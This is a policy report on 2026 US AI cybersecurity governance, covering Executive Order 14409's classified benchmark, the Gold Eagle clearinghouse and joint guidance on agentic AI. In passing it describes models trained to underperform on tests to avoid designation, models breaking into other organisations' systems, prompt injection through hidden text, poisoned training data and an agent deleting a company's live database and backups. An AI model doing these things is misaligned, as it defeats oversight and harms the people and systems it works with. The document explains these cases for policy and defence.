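Executive Order 14409 requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, that scores models on their cyber abilities, and to set the score above which a model is covered. The director of the NSA decides whether each model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.

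David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the framework should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to each new version of a model. The order does not define the threshold that way, but the classified document that sets it might.

There are sensible reasons to keep the tests secret. If they were published, a developer could train its model to do badly on them and escape designation, and attackers could learn which tasks the government most fears. The reasons for hiding the results are weaker. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves a company unsure whether it will learn why its model was covered. A company that disagrees cannot sue under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, which spent much of 2026 in a dispute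 with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the NSA would assess.

Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, objected that classified tests and nondisclosure agreements would delay getting the models to defenders. McConnell argued in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* that better security needs more information sharing.

The benchmark covers only what a cyberattacker could do with a model. A model that was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it was very good at helping someone make a biological weapon, or if anyone could trick it with a paragraph hidden in a letter. Most of the agencies' advice since 2020 is about protecting AI systems from attacks, but the framework does not test how well a model resists them.

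### Thirty days and the first users

A developer that joins the framework gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, the government therefore gets access before the first outside users, although news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The order does not specify how long the banks would have the model before its public release.

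An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump abandoned that draft in May and that a still earlier one would have made the review mandatory. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the final figure a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could fit the review into their other preparations without delaying a launch. He had heard from the lawyers who draft such orders that the 30 days include weekends.

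Thirty days is more than CISA had with Mythos Preview, which it received two months after the first companies did. That is enough time for agencies to fix flaws found by a model that have three-day or 14-day deadlines, but not those with 60-day deadlines.

The framework also gives the government a part in choosing the early users, but the order includes no criteria for the choice. A hospital group with early access to a model like Mythos can find and repair its own weaknesses, while one without it has to wait, and attackers may have a similar model by then. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the provision could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, gives a hypothetical example in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, in which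 officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has reported such a case, but without published criteria, outsiders would have trouble noticing less obvious favouritism.

### The framework nobody has published

The agencies finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, according to a White House official (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios reported that day that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In a post, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and said "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology (quoted in Forlini,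 *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). It seems not to have been released since. Conner listed basic matters that were still unknown, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute relies on developers' agreement to test models before release.

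Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt. PULSE's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) lists reports by Reuters and The Wall Street Journal that presidential advisers had told companies the government would not safety-test such models. The exemption protects small developers and academic researchers from delay, but it also excludes the models for which testing before release is most useful, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

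Usual allies of each party have criticized the secrecy. Semafor reported that the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute joined Public Citizen and Free Press in a letter about the lack of accountability. Smaller companies and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the discussions. The government could keep its test questions classified and still publish the procedure, including who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can object.

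### Testing agreements and export controls

Agreements with CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, also gave the government access to AI models before their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic had such agreements from 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed them too. TechTarget's *Security worries and warnings as AI use expands* reported that the agreements let CAISI and other agencies test models, including in classified settings, and let companies make changes voluntarily. It added that CAISI's standards for judging a threat were unclear.

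A month later, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that a directive had curbed CAISI. Executive Order 14409 does not name CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. The main government body with published experience of testing models was therefore marginal to the new arrangement.

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, the strongest measure of the year. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. The Center for American Progress reports that the whole public lost access, presumably because a company cannot quickly check each user's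 nationality. The government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security and let them return, and they were available again by early August.

The legal basis was doubtful. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, this definition fits chatbots badly, because a chatbot's answers do not exist until a user asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release. The department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025.

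On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone but limited the release at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. On 21 July Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, though there was no public sign that the government had pressed it to do so.

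### Licensing in all but name?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's limited preview. It argued that the order's voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of prior approval. The liberal Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion that summer, arguing that OpenAI could hardly treat a government request as optional after seeing the government take a competitor's product off the market.

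The timing and Altman's evident reluctance support this. But both episodes happened before the framework existed in August, so officials acted without an agreed procedure. A company might prefer a 30-day review to a sudden ban. The Center also accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

"Licensing" is a slightly misleading word for what happened, because a company that applies for a licence knows what it has to show and can usually appeal a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI had neither protection, so in that respect they were worse off than they would have been under a licensing law. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the restriction on Fable 5 "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

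Five Democratic senators made a similar commercial argument on 3 August, warning that customers who feared suddenly losing access to American models would turn to Chinese ones. In their letter, published as the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked what standards the administration used to restrict a model, which laws it relied on, and which officials decided.

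### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’* identifies the leaders as Elon Musk and top executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. By then several developers had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, beginning with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July.

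*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises the four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking or getting into systems they should not reach. An internal team would verify that the monitoring works. Outside auditors would assess the controls independently, and a committee of independent board members would read the audit reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

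These promises go further than CISA's Secure by Design pledge because they cover the behaviour of the models themselves and include outside audits. They are weaker on evidence because the companies do not have to publish the audits, so the public may never see one. The accord has no enforcement mechanism. When asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was "morally binding".

The accord could still gain some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies and is expected to compel documents and testimony. A company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them would be an obvious target for a deception claim, although the accord's wording may be too loose to prove deception.

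### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the government's personnel office, and the members include the vice president and the defence secretary, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force has 120 days to report, until around the start of February 2027.

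According to the standfirst of Geller (2026), *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The task force is to work with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, so CISA's views may reach it that way. But the task force's subjects include energy, transport, financial services and the water supply, and CISA exists to help those sectors defend themselves.

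The Force's reported charter includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. CISA's coming incident reporting rule will probably cover serious breaches of developers' own systems. The Force's version would add attacks on the safeguards, which are useful for a government to know about but which CISA's rule was not designed to cover. If the Force designs this requirement without CISA, a developer could have to report the same intrusion to two offices in two formats.

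Democrats doubted that the Force would produce enforceable protections. Its first meeting, in late October, dealt with how to apply existing liability laws to AI companies.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and government secrets. The agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

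In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The case for caution is strong, because replacing a widely used encryption method takes years and a published weakness can be exploited much sooner. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agreed that disclosure needs care but opposed slowing the research, since other countries and laboratories may find the same weaknesses. Because the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, outsiders can't easily tell whether it wants secrecy so that users have time to fix a weakness or so that its analysts can keep using it. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director can designate a model as covered,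 but neither the designation nor the reported request obliges a company to stop anything.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it already works. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out in May that CAISI had been testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024. It argued that developers could hand over models with new abilities a few weeks early, without legislation, and warned that a mandatory checkpoint would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had a similar concern and welcomed the order's attempt to avoid mandatory licensing. Victoria Espinel, who leads the software trade group BSA, praised the "voluntary and phased approach".

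The events of June count against the first of these arguments and only partly support the second. Officials took Fable 5 off the market even though Anthropic had a testing agreement, so voluntary testing had not settled what would happen when officials were alarmed. The president also found a way to block a product without a licensing law. Refusing to write such a law left that power without published limits.

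Supporters of mandatory testing mostly point to the companies' record. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The summer's breaches lend weight to their argument, since the companies involved lost control of their models despite having testing agreements and published safety policies. But a 30-day review might not have caught the problem, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before the company would have submitted them to anyone.

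On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed this to both real concern and self-interest, because large companies can afford reviews that small rivals cannot, and mandatory testing might shut Chinese open models out of the American market altogether.

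*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wrote to the administration in early October about industry's influence on the unpublished framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits, according to Politico's reporting in Fortune (2026). Officials would struggle to design tests for advanced models without help from the people who build them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also contributed to the joint guidelines of 2023. But those guidelines were public, so anyone could judge whether the companies had softened them.

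A day after Gold's report, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Negotiators from both parties had been working on a bill since at least September. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a version in which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing how to block a dangerous model through a procedure involving federal courts, where a company could challenge the decision. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, which the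 coalition had specifically opposed in its letter.

The best objection to mandatory testing is that officials might use it against companies they dislike, and a court procedure would address that. The tests might still be poor, however. Because the benchmark is classified, nobody outside the government can judge it. Reuters also could not determine what the bill would count as "reasonable" steps.

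Trump maintained in September that existing laws were enough and suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms, effective January 2027, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but Democrats will control the committees that can summon officials and ask for the framework.

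## July 2026: the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and the reporting schemes before it

Testing a model before release gives officials little information about what its developer discovers later, such as a hidden instruction that worked against customers or a list of flaws the model has found in widely used software. CISA usually finds out about these only if a company reports them.

Companies have several reasons not to report attacks on their AI systems. Suppose the hospital's vendor discovers that someone has poisoned its training letters with an odd phrase. A report would mainly help other vendors whose letters contain the phrase, many of them its rivals. A hospital might use the report in a lawsuit, a journalist might obtain it under freedom of information law, and sharing information with competitors might lead to accusations of collusion. An agency that cannot compel reports has to make reporting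 easy and safe, and CISA has been trying to do that for AI since 2024.

### Two exercises and a playbook

CISA held its first AI exercise with companies, a four-hour session, in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, CISA announced the next day. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry for planning and handling incidents, ran the exercise. Participants responded to a simulated attack on a system that used AI and practised sharing information between their organisations. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop (2024) that the exercise would "lay that groundwork" for working with key companies. In a second exercise later that year, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook.

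CISA wanted to find out what people need to know "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents", according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The agency published the scenarios but does not appear to have published a list of what went wrong.

The evidence from an attack like the one on the hospital will probably be hard to put together. After an ordinary break-in, responders exchange the addresses of the attacker's machines and copies of malicious files. After an attack through a patient's letter, the evidence is the paragraph of text, which the hospital has; the permissions the assistant had at the time, which the vendor knows; and the exact version of the model that followed the text, which the model company knows. None of them can explain the attack alone, and the letter also contains a patient's private details.

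CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, six days before the change of president. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*, it encourages companies to tell CISA about malicious activity they have seen against AI systems, suspicious behaviour, incidents and vulnerabilities, and to share threat assessments.

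The sender marks each item with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams already use, to show how widely it may be shared. Red information stays with the people who receive it. Amber information may go to others in their organisations and to clients who need it, green information may circulate among defenders generally, and anyone may see clear information. The vendor could mark the hostile paragraph green, so that others could look out for it, and the hospital's name red.

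The playbook is voluntary, and CISA does not appear to have published how many reports it has received as a result. The playbook also depends on CISA's working relationships with infrastructure operators. The Trump administration has since ended an important mechanism for collaborating with those operators and frozen many of CISA's partnerships with them, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### The proposed centre for AI threats

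Many industries run an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where members pool warnings about attacks. But if a bank and a hospital use the same language model, each industry's centre may receive reports of only part of an attack on that model. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings across industries.

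The proposed centre seems not to have opened. A lawyers' guide published by Mondaq in late summer 2026 covers federal, state and private schemes through which companies can share flaws found by AI, but it doesn't mention the centre. This evidence is indirect, since the guide is about software flaws and the centre would have had a wider job, but a working centre would have been an obvious thing to include.

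### The 2015 information-sharing law

The playbook's legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies may share information about threats and defences with each other and with the government. If they remove personal information first, they are protected from lawsuits over the sharing and exempt from antitrust law and from federal and state disclosure rules. The vendor would have to take the patient's details out of the letter before sending it. The hospital could then not sue the vendor for sharing the letter, but it could still sue over the leak itself.

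The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address AI. The act probably protects a report of text that tricks an AI assistant into sending out records, because its definition of threat information includes methods of defeating a security control. It is less clear whether the act protects a report that a model has started marking urgent letters as routine for no known reason, since there may have been no attack.

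*CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, reported that companies' sharing with the Department of Homeland Security had fallen to an all-time low even with the act in force. It listed continuing worries about liability, a narrow definition of what companies may share, too much low-value information, and agencies that gave little back. Renewing the act would not by itself address any of these problems.

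Congress wrote the act to last ten years and has since kept it alive with short extensions.

| Expiry date | What Congress did | Time without the law |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Revived it on 12 November, in the bill that ended a government shutdown | About six weeks |
| 30 January 2026 | Renewed it on 3 February | Four days |
| 30 September 2026 | Extended it four weeks early, on 2 September | None |
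| 11 December 2026 | Still negotiating on 3 December | Not yet known |

*Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (Morrison Foerster, 2025) describes the first lapse of CISA 2015, and *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (Inside Privacy, 2026) covers its renewal in February. The law did not expire on 30 September 2026 because a stopgap funding bill had already extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

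Almost everyone involved wants a longer renewal. The House's defence bill would extend the act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). On 1 November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision. The administration has also asked for an extension.

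The Senate's version of the defence bill omits the extension. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, will support a long renewal only with new limits on the agency CISA, whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. A change of committee leadership in 2027 could change that position, but the act expires before then. The defence bill is also caught in a dispute over the war with Iran. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that on 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was still negotiating a package that might include both the bill and government funding.

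If the act lapses again, the government's systems for exchanging threat data would probably keep working, because the department began building them under other powers. The Congressional Research Service expects the damage to come from companies' reluctance to use them. A company's lawyers may also hesitate to approve a sharing programme that could lose its legal protection every few months.

### AI flaws in the vulnerability catalogues

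Anyone who finds a software flaw can ask for an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public catalogue that gives each flaw a number. Someone checks that the flaw is real and that the finder has described it accurately. An authorised body then assigns the number, and an analyst scores the severity. Next, CISA adds the three judgements it supplies for Directive 26-04's deadlines. CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment* describes these judgements. NIST's National Vulnerability Database draws on the same entries.

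Flaws in the software around a model fit this process well. A bug in the program that opens the hospital's attachments gets an ordinary CVE entry, whether or not a language model reads the result. Some attacks through the model also get CVE numbers. Microsoft gave one to the 2025 email weakness in Copilot, but that entry covers only one route into one product.

The general tendency of language models to obey hidden instructions fits badly at nearly every step:

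- An entry names a product and the affected versions, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight without giving it a new name.
- The person checking a report has to reproduce the flaw, and a hostile letter that works on Monday may fail on Tuesday against the same model.
- The rules for counting flaws generally give separate numbers to problems that someone can fix separately. Thousands of differently worded letters exploit one weakness, and nobody knows how to fix it completely.
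- The severity depends on what the assistant may do. The same model would score low at a hospital where it only drafts replies and high at one where it sends email.

Poisoned training data raises similar difficulties, and the vendor may not know which phrase to put in the entry. MITRE's separate list of weakness types has included prompt injection since 2024, so engineers can name the problem consistently. But the list does not identify which products have each weakness, so it cannot trigger the deadlines in Directive 26-04.

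### Gold Eagle

By mid-2026 the most urgent problem with vulnerability reporting was the number of flaws that AI was finding in ordinary software. Companies testing Claude Mythos Preview reportedly found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. Many of the people who had to handle such reports were volunteers maintaining open-source software. Attackers were also moving faster. In March the security company Mandiant found that attacks on new flaws came an average of seven days before the patch.

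Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for these flaws. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury houses the programme, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The government did not name the participating companies, but Anthropic has said it would take part.

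Gold Eagle is meant to stop everyone from scanning the same software, sort real and urgent flaws from the rest, and get fixes to the people who need them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, called open-source developers "important partners" in this work.

On 14 August, CISA and the Treasury released the software for handling reports. It works with an older platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run VINCE since 2020 and has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988. In July, some accounts described reports arriving in VINCE and then going to Gold Eagle for sorting. In August, ExecutiveGov (2026) described the reverse order, in which flaws found with AI go to Gold Eagle first and only those that pass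 its checks reach VINCE.

### From report to patch

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to search the software it depends on for flaws. The model finds one in a free component that volunteers maintain and that the hospital's assistant also uses to open attachments. The flaw lets anyone who sends a malformed file run commands on the server that opens it.

1. **Report.** The bank sends its finding to Gold Eagle. If an employee had found the flaw by hand, CISA would want the report to go straight to VINCE.
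2. **Checking.** Gold Eagle tests whether the flaw is real. CISA has not published the method, but a sound check would open the file on an isolated copy of the component and see whether the command runs.
3. **Removing duplicates.** Two other companies have scanned the same component and described the bug in different words. Gold Eagle combines the three reports, so the volunteers have to read only one.
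4. **A case in VINCE.** If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case. CERT/CC contacts the volunteers and the makers of products that contain the component, including the hospital's vendor. A person reporting a flaw can join the discussion or remain anonymous, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026).
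5. **The fix.** The volunteers write a patch, and the vendor tests it in the assistant. Nobody can order them to hurry, but CERT/CC's usual policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch.
6. **Publication.** The flaw gets a CVE number, and CERT/CC posts a description and the remedy. Under Directive 26-04 a Veterans Affairs hospital might have only three days to install the patch, while a private hospital would choose its own date.

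Removing duplicates probably saves the most work, because several companies running similar models on the same code will often find the same bugs. The checking may matter less than it would have a year ago. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense before reporting them.

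The government does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or turned into patches. The launch statement said only that the clearinghouse had "begun to intake and prioritize" flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, urged officials in August to record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The median time from report to patch and the share of confirmed flaws left unfixed would be more useful measures than the number of reports, which duplicates would inflate.

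### Who runs it

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration had not named the agency in charge of daily operations or explained how it would protect sensitive data. Moussouris thought the Treasury was the wrong agency to lead Gold Eagle because researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA and give it back the job Congress had assigned it.

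One practical reason for the Treasury's role is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. CISA replied in its August fact sheet that it helps run the clearinghouse, but it did not specify who would have the final say if the Treasury wanted a banking flaw handled first and CISA was more worried about a water utility.

According to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026), one advantage of using the Software Engineering Institute is that businesses can give it sensitive information with less fear of helping a rival. The institute is a federally funded research centre, which must be independent and generally may not compete with private companies. But the Pentagon sponsors it while the Treasury leads Gold Eagle, so the legal arrangement for directing the institute's work could affect how the programme runs.

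CERT/CC may also be too small. Moussouris said it lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Automation speeds up the first three steps in the bank's example, but someone still has to contact the software makers and settle disagreements between them. If CERT/CC cannot keep up, reports would wait at Gold Eagle instead of in the volunteers' inboxes.

### No power to require a fix

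Companies can ignore Gold Eagle or receive a confirmed report and do nothing. Luta Security compared a disclosure programme without the internal capacity to act on reports to "an organism without a digestive system". Publishing a flaw puts some pressure on the vendor because its customers can see the flaw, but attackers can see it too.

The power to compel fixes would not help much with open-source software. The volunteers who maintain it owe the government nothing, and many would abandon their projects if it threatened them. They need people who can write and test patches, and Cybersecurity Dive's experts thought the clearinghouse could help with that. For example, users sometimes write their own patches for unsupported old versions, and Gold Eagle could tell others about them. The case for compulsion is stronger when a commercial vendor sells an AI assistant to hospitals and doesn't fix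 a confirmed flaw. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act will require vendors to fix such flaws starting in December 2027.

Lorenc thought the government had an important role in telling people about flaws and how to respond. Officials may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, which software makers usually do not. That knowledge helps only if agencies share it, and companies have complained for years that the government gives them little in return.

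### Overlap with other schemes

Noah Ringler, a former AI policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could have put more money into existing ones. Besides the CVE list, the National Vulnerability Database and VINCE, there were several programmes that industry had started within a few months, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. Stamos said the private sector was "doing a great job" and did not need the government. His employer sells security for AI-written code, so it has an interest in that view.

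CISA replied that Gold Eagle supplements private and community efforts rather than replacing them. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* quotes the agency calling it "a powerful additional source of vulnerability reporting at scale". This is a fair answer for VINCE, because Gold Eagle sorts reports before a case opens there, but a weaker one for the industry programmes, which also sort and check reports. Lorenc expects a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order. Until someone publishes one, the bank in the example could reasonably send its report to three places and create the duplicates that Gold Eagle is meant to remove.

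Moussouris also doubted that the government could stop duplicate scanning, since researchers around the world will scan whatever they like. She thought coordinating government agencies' own scanning was a more realistic aim.

### Secrets in one place

A database of confirmed, unpatched flaws is one of the most valuable things a hacker could steal. Security specialists raised this objection to European reporting rules in 2023, and it applies more strongly to Gold Eagle, which collects flaws that may be known only to their finders.

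Companies may have a similar worry about the government itself. The order gives the director of the NSA a consulting role in the clearinghouse, and the NSA uses software flaws to spy on foreign targets. The administration had not published confidentiality rules when Gold Eagle launched, and companies cannot tell from the launch statement whether the NSA could exploit a flaw while the software's maker was still working on a patch. If the government promised in writing that the NSA could not, it would lose some intelligence but might receive more reports.

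Gold Eagle also relies on the protections of the 2015 act, which expire on 11 December unless Congress extends them. Mondaq's guide suggests that contracts with the government could replace some of these protections. A large bank can negotiate such a contract, but a volunteer who maintains a component alone probably won't.

### Flaws that AI finds and flaws in AI

Nearly everything officials have published about Gold Eagle concerns flaws that AI finds in software. If the bank's model had discovered that the hospital's assistant obeys hidden instructions, the report would fit the process less easily. Gold Eagle might confirm that the assistant obeys the instructions in one particular letter, but it would have no patch to distribute, and CERT/CC would have to decide whether the vendor or the company that trained the assistant's model was responsible for the weakness. The bank would probably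 do better to tell the vendor directly and send CISA a warning under the 2025 playbook.

CISA's existing incident channels, rather than the clearinghouse, handle reports of attacks in progress. The clearinghouse also does not cover misbehaviour by models during training, before there is any product to patch.

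## May and October 2026: guidance on AI agents in use and in training

Gold Eagle handles flaws that someone can patch. An AI agent can do serious damage without any such flaw, because its owner has given it permission to delete files, send email or spend money. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched login credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the company's live database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

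A person may notice a chatbot's bad answer before acting on it, but an agent may have finished acting before anyone looks. IT Brew also cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent. That suggests such incidents are common, but it doesn't show how many were as bad as the one at PocketOS.

### Advice to start small

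On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance for organisations that build, sell or use agents. The ACSC, CISA, the NSA, the NCSC and the cyber agencies of Canada and New Zealand jointly issued it. In their joint guidelines of 2023, the agencies had mostly assumed a single system. The new guidance also covers groups of agents that pass work to each other, and agents that create other agents to do part of a task.

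The agencies' main advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider whether they need an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping a tedious process may be safer than automating it. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise being able to undo an agent's actions over efficiency.

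This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' opening observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they "support mission-critical capabilities". An electricity company that already relies on agents for such work can no longer start with harmless tasks. The agencies do not say whether it should withdraw the agents or only add safeguards.

### Five kinds of risk

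Suppose a building firm buys an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against the firm's orders and pays them from its bank account. Each of the five kinds of risk the agencies describe could cost the firm money.

| Kind of risk | What the agencies mean | How it could affect the building firm |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | The agent can edit supplier records as well as pay bills, so someone who misleads it can change a supplier's bank account number |
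| Design and configuration | Someone has set the system up insecurely | The agent checked who may approve payments only when it started up, and still accepts approvals from a manager who has left |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | The firm tells the agent to avoid late fees, so it pays invoices that the firm is disputing |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | A stock agent misreads a delivery note, and the payment agent accepts this as proof that 500 windows have arrived |
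| Accountability | Nobody can trace why something happened | Three agents handled a duplicate payment, and their separate records don't show which one made the mistake |

ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate privilege risk with a similar case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent gains the agent's powers, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. In the records, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, so nobody notices for some time. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", meaning that someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority on their behalf.

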